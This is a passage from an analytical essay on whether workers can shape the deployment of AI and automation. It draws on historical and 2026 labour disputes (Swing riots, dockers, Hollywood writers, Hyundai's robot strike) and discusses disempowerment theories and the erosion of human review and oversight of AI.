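The 42 per cent figure is uncertain, and Caprettini and Voth did not include it in the main text of the published article. Advertisements are a poor record of who owned machines. Before the riots, newspapers had advertised threshing machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters later attacked them. If farmers near the riots kept their machines but became afraid to advertise them, the data would show a decline in adoption that never happened. The comparison of soils cannot rule this out, because it concerns the causes of the riots and not their aftermath. Still, the result matches the account of the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote in 1952 that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

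Farmers could afford to do without the machines partly because the cost gap was small. Oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, and many men were looking for work in winter. England's system of poor relief narrowed the gap further. Each parish supported its own poor from a local tax, so when a farmer dismissed his threshers, he and his neighbours might have to pay for their relief. Voth and Caprettini estimate that unemployment rose about two percentage points more in winter where the machines had spread.

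Suppose a machine costs a farmer £12 a year and saves him £20 in winter wages, while the men it replaces receive £10 in relief. If he pays a tenth of the local tax, his share of the relief is £1 and he gains £7. But the parish's taxpayers together spend £22 on the machine and the relief to save £20 in wages. The farmer profits because his neighbours pay most of the relief, and if every farmer buys a machine, they all end up worse off. With figures like these, farmers who gave up their machines together would lose nothing, although each would still be tempted to keep his own.

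The Corn Laws also limited the foreign competition that farmers in southern England faced, by restricting grain imports until 1846. These farmers did have to compete with farmers elsewhere in Britain who still used machines. But many were tenants, and a landlord who wanted peace on his estate could lower the rent to offset a tenant's small loss.

Machine threshing became normal later in the century, as steam engines improved and labourers left for the towns. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably describe the riots as a barrier that delayed mechanisation. In the meantime, the labourers kept some winter work and won some wage increases, but hundreds of convicted rioters were imprisoned or transported to Australia. Farmers seem to have lost fairly little. Because the labourers had no lasting organisation and had obtained no promise about the future, they had no claim to a share of the savings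 when the machines came back.

### The West Coast dock agreement of 1960

Dockers on the American Pacific coast obtained such a claim. After a major strike in 1934, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, gained considerable control over how ships were loaded. Its rules limited the weight of each crane load, set minimum gang sizes and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. These rules preserved jobs and made the work less exhausting, but also raised shipping costs and gave employers less reason to buy machinery.

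By the late 1950s the union's president, Harry Bridges, had concluded that it could delay mechanisation but not prevent it. He thought dockers should sell their rules while employers would still pay for them. In October 1960 the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers. The agreement let employers change working methods and introduce machines, as long as they did not make the work unsafe or too onerous.

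In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers and agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. Part of the money funded early retirement and a lump sum of nearly $8,000 for long-serving men who retired at 65. The rest guaranteed dockers a minimum income if machines reduced their work.

Both sides gained a lot. Employers saved on labour as the old rules disappeared, and older dockers could leave with money that few manual workers had ever received. Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that the companies did not need to use the income guarantee. But casual workers and men on the union's secondary list got much less and did not have the same protection. Young people who might have become dockers got nothing, though they would find far fewer jobs on the waterfront. Those who stayed also had less say over their work. A second agreement in 1966 let companies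 employ some men permanently instead of taking a different crew from the union's hiring hall each day. Resentment of this contributed to a long strike in 1971 and 1972.

The agreement worked partly because it covered the whole coast. A shipping company could not avoid it by moving from San Francisco to Seattle or Los Angeles, and an employer who paid into the fund did not have to worry that a rival in the next port paid nothing. For most Pacific cargo, a detour to a port outside the agreement would have cost more than it saved. Every firm could therefore adopt the cheaper method and compensate the workers without much risk that an outsider would undercut it.

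Shipping containers later made it easier for outsiders to compete. Dockers had always packed and unpacked cargo on the waterfront, but a company could have a container filled at an inland warehouse by workers in another union or in none. Trains could also carry containers across the continent, so Pacific ports competed more directly with those on other coasts. Containers had widened the market beyond the area the agreement covered.

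Containers were still rare on the Pacific coast in 1960, and neither side knew how much labour they would save. With hindsight, the dockers may have sold their work rules for too little. They were able to sell them because employers still needed dockers to load and unload ships, and a strike would have left cargo sitting in every port on the coast.

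## Can workers still affect deployment when AI can do their jobs?

Since 2023, screenwriters, dockers on other American coasts and South Korean car workers have bargained over AI or automation. Like the Pacific dockers in 1960, they bargained while their employers still needed them. Their agreements are therefore better evidence of what workers can win before a machine can do their jobs than of what they could win afterwards.

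The agreements also restrain employers to very different degrees. A ban keeps a technology out of the workplace. A veto lets the union refuse a particular use of it. Under a right to consultation, the employer must inform or talk to the union but can then go ahead. Compensation lets the employer adopt the technology in return for giving workers money or guaranteed jobs.

### Writers and dockers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, was on strike from May to September 2023. It had asked for limits on AI, and the studios at first offered only an annual meeting about new technology. The contract that ended the strike went much further, although it did not ban AI. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must disclose that AI generated it and cannot treat it as source material. Writers earn less for adapting existing material than for an original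 script, so if AI drafts counted as source material, a studio could generate a rough story for almost nothing and hire a writer at the lower rate. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

The contract blocked one way for studios to save money with AI, but it did not require them to order as many scripts as before. It also left open whether they could train AI on scripts they already owned.

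Hollywood writers approved a successor to their 2023 contract in April 2026. According to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026), the new contract runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps the 2023 language on AI. Studios also agreed to inform the guild and negotiate if they use writers' work to train commercial AI systems, but they did not promise to pay for that use.

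The two sides reached this deal about three weeks into their talks, which WTOP News' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026) calls a stark contrast to 2023. The speed does not show that the guild was strong. John August, who co-chaired its negotiating committee, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026), that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike while the industry was contracting. The guild's top priority was its health fund, which had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) attributes this loss to rising costs and to work that writers lost because of the strike. The studios agreed to contribute most of the $321 million needed to rescue the fund. The 2023 strike had won rules on AI,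 but it also left the guild more dependent on its employers' money three years later.

Actors followed in June with their own four-year contract. Their union's magazine, SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), lists "more AI protections" among the gains and says the studios proposed the fourth year for stability. The extra year extends the protections but delays the next negotiation to 2030, when AI may be able to do much more of the work. Unions can also face disputes over AI as employers. When the writers approved their deal, the Writers Guild's own staff in the west had been on strike for two months, partly over AI.

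Dockers on the American East and Gulf coasts came closest to a ban on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024. Employers conceded a pay rise of 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides settled the dispute over automation the following January. The resulting contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers under remote supervision, but must guarantee jobs alongside it.

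This is strong evidence that workers can hold back existing technology, because Rotterdam has had an automated container terminal since 1993. The dockers had leverage because their contract covered every major port from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company could not easily avoid it. They also had a powerful ally in Donald Trump, who said in December 2024, as president-elect, that the savings from automation were nowhere near worth the harm to dockers.

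The dockers' most important advantage may have been time. An American port that wanted to copy Rotterdam would have to rebuild its terminals over several years and would need its dockers throughout, so they could strike long before the new cranes were ready. An insurer replacing its claims handlers with software might need only months, and could test the software on old claims without the handlers' cooperation.

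### Hyundai's humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai unveiled a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It planned to use the robots at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other sites. Hyundai's South Korean union announced the same month that "not a single robot" would enter a production line without its agreement, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*.

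The union is alarmed because robots could cost the company much less than workers. It calculates that three workers covering a full day at the average salary cost 300 million won (about $204,000) a year, whereas a robot would need only maintenance after purchase. Asia Today's *‘아틀라스’ 생산라인 공습… 노사갈등 새 뇌관으로* cites industry estimates that an Atlas costs about 200 million won to buy and up to 15 million won a year to run.

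If a robot lasts five years, it costs 275 million won, while one worker on the average salary costs 500 million over that time. Hyundai's plants run two shifts, so a robot that worked both at half a person's pace would do one person's work and save 225 million won. At a quarter of a person's pace, it would do only half a person's work and lose 25 million. The cost gap determines how much room employers and unions have to bargain, and it depends on the robot's speed, which nobody has yet demonstrated in ordinary production.

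In April the union turned its opposition into demands for new hiring, a fixed monthly wage, and guarantees for jobs and working conditions affected by AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *현대차 노조, ‘완전월급제’ 카드 꺼냈다…아틀라스 도입 정조준*. Production workers earn much of their pay from overtime, so robots could cut their income even if no one lost a job. In June, 92 per cent of voters authorised a strike. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) describes the union's central demand as a veto over the robots.

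Partial stoppages began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then the strikes had stopped the lines for about 120 hours over the two shifts. Industry sources quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated that the company had lost 55,200 vehicles in production and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

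Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns* reports the union's estimate that the settlement was worth 40.84 million won to each member this year. Across 39,638 members, that comes to about 1.6 trillion won. The company also agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and to drop damages claims against the union. The two sides left the fixed monthly wage for longer-term discussion.

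The union did not get the veto. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses. Hyundai also promised to share information about its plans. In January the union had treated the robots as a choice made for profit, but by August, according to the company, it had accepted that AI and robotics were essential to Hyundai's competitiveness and survival.

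Members approved the agreement with 61.5 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 78.6 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. They voted on the whole package, so we cannot tell from the result how many would have held out for the veto.

Hyundai's workers might have won the promise of consultation without striking. Kia, which belongs to the same group, reached a deal on the same day without a strike. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that Kia and its union agreed to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into job security. The similar wording suggests that such a promise is easy for a company to make, though Kia's managers may have conceded it because they had watched Hyundai's lines stop.

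Hyundai's Korean workers bargained over robots that were not yet doing their jobs. The robots will start in Georgia, where the union does not represent the workforce. BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce* (2026) reports that in 2028 the robots will only put parts in the order the assembly line needs. Hyundai hopes they will be assembling components by 2030.

Rival manufacturers had not gone much further by early 2026. In *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, Chea (2026) warns that the union could make Hyundai fall behind companies such as Tesla, which has no company-wide union. Yet Tesla was using its robots on a trial basis to move goods around one factory. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months, less than a full-time employee would have. Chea cites BMW as a company whose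 strong unions did not obstruct its use of robots, but the workers at the South Carolina plant have no union.

AI had not visibly replaced many workers in Hollywood either. Writers had less work in 2026, but accounts of the contract attribute this to a long decline in film and television production, not to AI.

### When the employer no longer needs the strikers

Hyundai's strikes cost it about 19 billion won in sales for every hour the production lines were stopped, though the final loss could be smaller because some buyers may have waited for their cars. If robots could run the lines alone, a year-long strike by the same workers would cost the company nothing and save it their wages.

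The main objection to any hope based on worker resistance is that workers would lose their leverage once AI can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as part of a wider loss of influence. They do not expect revolt to make up for it, because a state with AI-run policing and surveillance could contain a revolt.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that lives on oil revenue can pay its army and officials without educating its citizens or asking for their consent to taxes, and many oil-rich countries are both poor and repressive. Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect on companies and states that now need skilled people. They acknowledge exceptions such as Norway, which had a firmly established democracy before it found oil. Norway's example suggests that institutions can survive the loss of the incentives that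 supported them, provided people build the institutions before those incentives disappear.

They also expect companies to replace staff from the bottom up, starting by hiring fewer juniors. This would weaken unions without giving them an obvious moment to strike, because the companies wouldn't be dismissing anyone. Hyundai's union seems to have understood this when it demanded new recruits. But if its 39,638 members were spread evenly over forty-year careers, about 2,000 would retire every two years. Unless the company also hired others, 500 recruits over that period would replace only a quarter of them.

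Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff make the objection from within Marxism in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They draw a good deal on the workerist tradition but object to the optimism of its later followers, such as Antonio Negri, who believed that computers and networks were making workers more capable of running production for themselves. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors see AI as a way for capital to become independent of workers.

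Their most unorthodox claim is that capitalism could in principle continue without human workers. Marxists have usually taken Marx's theory of value to mean that only human labour creates value, so a fully automated capitalism would destroy its own source of profit. The authors argue that a machine with general intelligence could learn new jobs much as a person does, and so might have something equivalent to labour-power. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast. If they are right, Tronti was wrong to expect capital to preserve a working class. The workerist cycle would also end, because the employer's next reorganisation would not bring together a new workforce that could learn to fight.

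Even if Marx's theory of value is wrong, the fear of losing wage-earning customers might not stop companies from automating. They could sell to one another, to governments and to wealthy owners instead.

However, workers' leverage depends on whether the rest of the business can carry on without them, so it need not decline in step with the number of jobs. Suppose AI takes over nine of the ten stages in making a car, and people still do the tenth. If every car has to pass through that stage, a strike by the few remaining workers stops the whole plant, as a few dozen people could at Fiat. In the insurance company, by contrast, handlers who deal only with disputed injury claims cannot hold up payments for broken windows.

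A small group may also use its power only for itself. If 30 of 300 handlers remain, the company can afford to double their pay, and they would take a risk by striking for colleagues who have already left.

Resistance could also speed up replacement. Asia Today lists freedom from strikes among the advantages of humanoid robots, which fits Presidente's finding that workers' bargaining power can lead employers to buy machines. Hyundai announced its original plan before the 2026 strikes, so the strikes cannot have caused it, but they may affect how many robots the company buys. The Korean union already complains that Hyundai is moving production to Georgia.

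### Opposition without leverage

Jedlička thinks this kind of forecast leaves out conflict. In the gradual disempowerment scenarios he examines, each loss of influence leads to the next, and hardly anyone pushes back. He finds this implausible because disruptive technical change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, including by the Luddites and the Swing rioters. He also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers harmed by earlier machinery.

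Jedlička's most useful point is that opposition can grow before a technology arrives, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If opposition became strong enough to change how societies develop, use or govern AI, he would call the result a "social singularity". A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed people into preventing it. Hyundai's union acted roughly as he would expect when it went on strike about two years before the first robot was due in Georgia.

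Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a defeated revolt can strengthen the existing order. He makes a good case that people will resist disempowerment, but he does not show that they could prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could still hold in a future full of strikes and riots, as long as people lost most of them. Jedlička criticises them for assuming that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolution, but he does not explain what would give protesters power once employers and governments could do without their work.

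Workers may still be able to affect deployment because AI itself depends on them. People have to manufacture the chips, build the data centres, connect them to the grid and repair them. A few well-placed groups might therefore have the kind of leverage that dockers have, and could use it on behalf of people whose own strikes no longer matter.

How much workers could affect deployment depends on where they work. A strike at a chip factory would reduce the supply of new processors, but those already installed would keep running for years. Electricians could delay a new data centre by months, which would matter a great deal to a company racing its rivals, but its existing models would keep running elsewhere. Technicians at an existing site could refuse to make repairs, but the owner could move much of the computing to another site. Power workers could cause the fastest disruption, but cutting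 electricity to a region would also affect homes and hospitals, and many governments restrict strikes in essential services.

These workers are better placed to slow AI than to stop it, and it is unclear why they would want to do either. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that record bonuses at the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix raised pay expectations in other South Korean industries before the Hyundai dispute. Chip workers who profit from demand for AI have little reason to stop supplying the chips. Jedlička himself expects people whose living depends on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend its expansion. Engineers at AI companies have the same conflict of interest, though some have organised against particular uses of their work.

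Robots might eventually learn to do these jobs too. Wiring a building or repairing a cooling system is probably harder to automate than much office work, so electricians may keep their leverage after accountants have lost theirs.

### Votes and laws

Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and the political influence of retired people suggests that voters don't need jobs to have power. Voters can also affect more employers than any union can, because a law can bind every employer in a market. Jedlička adds that whether the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. Political opposition could therefore grow faster than AI actually replaces workers.

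Recent disputes show some of this power and several of its limits. Trump's support probably helped the East Coast dockers, although they had already shown they could close the ports. In 2023 and 2024, California lawmakers passed bills that would have required a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters, a union representing many truck drivers, campaigned for both bills and won legislative majorities without striking, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

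Hyundai's workers also depend on the legislature. Their agreement raises the retirement age from 60 to 65 only if the law changes. A South Korean law could in principle also require a union's consent before any manufacturer used humanoid robots. But it would not apply to Hyundai's plant in Georgia, which the company plans to expand from 300,000 to 500,000 cars a year by 2028. Korean workers might keep their veto and still lose production to Georgia.

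Jedlička expects such differences between countries to persist. He thinks the European Union may absorb the shock of lost jobs better than the United States because it has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security. If so, disempowerment would vary in extent and timing from country to country. Drago and Laine would reply that a state may become less willing to protect people when it stops relying on their taxes. That could take decades, and courts and constitutions might slow it further. Even so, the case for relying on politics is strongest while citizens still have other forms of power to back up their votes.

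### Bargaining before the machine arrives

Workers who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. Justine Bateman, a writer, actor and AI consultant, made this argument during the 2023 Hollywood strikes: "In three years, we won't have this kind of leverage" (quoted in Park and Tegmark, 2023, *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*).

Three years later, the writers had kept their rules on AI and gained a promise of talks about training. Bateman's prediction was too pessimistic if she meant that the studios could scrap the earlier deal. It looks more accurate if she meant that the writers would lose bargaining strength, since August described members as relieved to avoid a strike. But their position had weakened mainly because studios were making fewer films and programmes, so the episode is not much of a test of what happens when AI can write a usable script.

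Early bargaining is most valuable if it secures something that will last after workers lose their leverage. The dockers' ban and the writers' rules both expire in 2030, and each union will then have to defend them with whatever power it has left. Hyundai's promise to consult could become a formality if its workers can no longer back their objections with a strike.

A pension or a share in the company's profits is safer. Hyundai's settlement includes 15 company shares for each worker. At their late-January price, these would be worth about 7.7 million won, less than a tenth of the average salary. They could not replace a job, but they would still pay dividends if robots did all the work and wages stopped. To support a family on dividends, workers would need far more shares, and they would have to get them while the company still needed something from them.

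Park and Tegmark propose legislation to make temporary victories permanent. They regard government policy as perhaps the most important area of conflict, because a law could extend protections like the writers' to people who have no union. Passing such a law would require support from many people whose jobs were not yet in danger.

### Why people who are next in line do not help

Park and Tegmark try to explain why that support is so often missing. In their model, one side wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and the other wants no such limits. They fight a series of battles along a line, and each battle moves the front by one place. The first side is divided into *m* parts and the second into *n*, and the second is *s* times as strong overall. The first side's chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*), so it is less likely to win when it is more divided.

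Suppose the side that wants no limits is twice as strong as its opponents and has two parts. If the opponents are united, they have a one in two chance of winning each battle and a one in three chance of winning the whole conflict. If they split into two groups, such as illustrators whom AI has already replaced and accountants who expect to be safe for some years, their chances fall to one in three for each battle and one in five for the whole conflict.

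Uniting therefore raises the chance of victory by about 13 percentage points. Suppose supporting the illustrators would cost each accountant $1,000 in donations and lost pay. That is worthwhile only if she values victory at more than $7,500. She may value it less because she underestimates the threat to her own job or cares much less about next year's income than this year's. Park and Tegmark call the first attitude naive and the second myopic. Someone who expects to gain from AI, as chip workers might, has no reason to contribute.

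Her decision also depends on how strong she thinks the other side is. If she thinks it is so weak that it will lose anyway, she sees no need to help. If she thinks it is twenty times as strong as her own side, instead of twice, she will put the chance of victory below 1 per cent even with unity. She could then make so little difference that victory would have to be worth more than $150,000 to justify the same $1,000. A widespread belief that disempowerment is inevitable can therefore make it more likely, by persuading people that resistance would be wasted.

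Park and Tegmark collect statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage such attitudes, including some that present the outcome as unavoidable. They accept that these statements do not prove intent to divide anyone. Their main contemporary example is digital artists, some of whom saw the image generators of 2022 as a threat while others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Park and Tegmark write that by 2023 the generators had improved enough to take away many artists' income. They support this mostly with social-media posts and sample images, so the example illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

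The model also leaves out free-riding, because it assumes that a coalition forms only if every member agrees, which makes each person's decision crucial. In a real movement, an accountant can leave the resisting to others and still benefit if they win, so even someone who is neither naive nor defeatist may do nothing. Unions have traditionally dealt with this by collecting dues from everyone they represent, or by putting pressure on those who cross a picket line. A loose alliance of illustrators, accountants and truck drivers has no way to do either.

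Solidarity is easier where one group's victory directly helps the next. Park and Tegmark credit the writers' 2023 contract with setting the tone for the actors' deal later that year. Actors and writers bargain with the same studios, often work on the same productions and were on strike together for part of that summer.

Park and Tegmark suggest that the studios might have joined the writers, since companies that generate video could eventually replace studios too. That is possible, but a studio could instead buy the technology or use it to make cheaper films with fewer writers. It may prefer to face the threat from AI companies with a smaller wage bill.

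The people with the most to lose may not belong to any of these groups yet. A twenty-year-old who would have joined Hyundai in 2030 has no vote in its union and cannot go on strike. Current members might reasonably trade away jobs that nobody holds for higher pay or earlier retirement, much as the Pacific dockers did in 1960. If employers replace people mainly by hiring fewer new workers, existing workers can bargain successfully for the rest of their careers even as the workforce shrinks.

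## What follows for the oversight of AI?

AI oversight is people's ability to examine, limit, correct or stop an AI system and its deployment. It requires someone who knows enough to notice a mistake and has the authority to act on it. An employer can take away that knowledge or authority while keeping the person in the job, as some American manufacturers did when they left machinists at the lathes but moved the programming to an office.

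*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces this concern to Harry Braverman, who revived Marx's analysis of work in the 1970s. Braverman argued that managers gain control by separating conception from execution, so that managers plan the work and workers only carry it out. A claims handler who approves an AI system's decisions has lost most of both kinds of work. She no longer works out what a policyholder should receive or writes the letter, but her approval still makes the decision official.

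### Who has time to check

Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers who each settle 20 claims a day. Software then starts drafting all 400 decisions, and a person needs six minutes to check a draft properly. Five handlers can check them all, which saves the company 15 salaries. If one handler checks them all, the company saves 19 salaries, but she has only 72 seconds for each draft in an eight-hour day. Careful review costs four salaries more than careless review, and a careless rival's mistakes may take years to come to light, so competition can weaken oversight even if no manager decides to abolish it.

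Software companies provide good evidence on this because they record who checked what. A developer submits a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were.

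AI developers' own code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate dropped below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so they were less careful than their colleagues even then.

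Automated reviewers do not necessarily save people time. After software projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Bots also submitted more and larger changes. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7 per cent of code reviewers considered low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 25.9 per cent who called them a major problem.

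Some companies no longer want people to review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software firm StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The case for such a rule is that human review slows production and software may do the job as well. Results from He and colleagues give it some support. Developers at the company they studied did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes than before, so either automated review made up for hastier human review or much of the earlier human review had achieved little.

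However, developers undo only the mistakes they notice. If nobody understood how part of the program worked anymore, that rate would not reveal it until something broke. Even software that is excellent at finding errors may not settle what counts as an error. An automated checker could confirm that all the insurer's decisions follow company policy, but a policyholder may think the policy itself is unfair. Someone has to be able to hear that complaint and change the policy.

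### Whether reviewers can still disagree

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Giving them a computer's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

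Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A handler faces the same obstacle if approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it requires writing a paragraph.

Automation bias is far from universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded it less than 10 per cent of the time, both among members of the public and among members of the US Military Academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the strongest evidence for the bias came from people recruited online, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much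 weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for employers who keep experts as reviewers, but those experts learned their trade by doing it, and their successors may only ever have approved a machine's work.

Colonoscopy offers the most direct evidence on whether people lose skill this way, because hospitals can switch off the software that points out polyps and see what doctors find without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations they did without the software. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

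*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before, during and after using the software. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3 per cent before and 27.2 per cent after, which is not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software, and showed no loss of skill afterwards.

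The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. Budzyń and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11 and 47 per cent. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. Training may matter as well. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had learned with such software later performed better.

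These doctors all still did the whole examination themselves. People who only approve a machine's findings get much less practice and would probably lose more skill.

An employer can design the job to prevent some of this. The insurer could have its handlers settle 20 of the 400 files each day from scratch, before they see the software's drafts. At 24 minutes per file, that would take one extra handler. The handlers would stay in practice, and the company would learn where they and the software disagree. The company would also have to stop counting rejected drafts as lost output, because a handler who misses her target whenever she disagrees with the software has little real authority. But the company bears the cost of these measures while much of the benefit goes to policyholders, so few insurers are likely to adopt them unless someone requires it.

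### Rights over deployment

The European Union's AI Act imposes some of these duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

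Neither article limits how many decisions an employer can give one person to check. A regulator might argue that 72 seconds per file is not adequate support, but Article 26 also protects the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies may therefore gain by installing a system early and avoiding significant changes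 to its design. The regulation also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and companies now need only take measures to help staff learn about it.

Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but not to get their agreement. The duty depends on what the system is for, not on how many jobs it replaces. Software that helps decide which handlers to dismiss would normally be high-risk, but software that does the handlers' work would not be high-risk merely because it makes them redundant.

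National laws can go further. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer cannot introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter. Much workplace AI records what its users do, so councils have considerable influence over how employers introduce it. They have less power over job losses. When an employer plans large-scale redundancies, the council can usually insist on compensation, but it cannot veto the plan.

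California has adopted a narrower rule, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on one must have a person corroborate the result, and must drop the result if that person cannot. The employee receives written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

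The effect of human review depends largely on what counts as corroboration. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the automated result. If a system recommends firing a driver for twelve late deliveries, a reviewer could confirm the number in the system's records and approve the dismissal without checking whether a road closure caused the delays.

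The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $60 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 12 per cent. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so the employer risks losing more than that. Once a worker shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not mainly rely on the system.

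The law is still a modest success for organised labour. The California Senate notes that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and it passed by 28 to 10 in one house and 53 to 14 in the other. HR Dive reports that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before because he thought it burdened businesses that used even innocuous tools. But the new law covers dismissals that an AI system recommends, not dismissals made because an AI system can do the work, so an insurer whose managers decide to replace 15 handlers with software would not break it.

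Giving workers more power than this also carries a risk, because they may use it to protect their jobs at the expense of safety. Experienced doctors, for example, could have blocked the polyp software to preserve their status, leaving their inexperienced colleagues' patients worse off. Workers' motives are often mixed. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees raise concerns about authoritarianism and the climate, and also object that the company is investing in a future "where it's easier to discard us".

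Workers' warnings can be true even when their motives are mixed. A claims handler who fears for her job may also be the first to notice that the software rejects valid claims. A right to inspect the system, report faults and have them independently investigated would do little to save her job, but it would put her knowledge to use without giving her a veto over a system that helps policyholders.

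### Employees of AI companies

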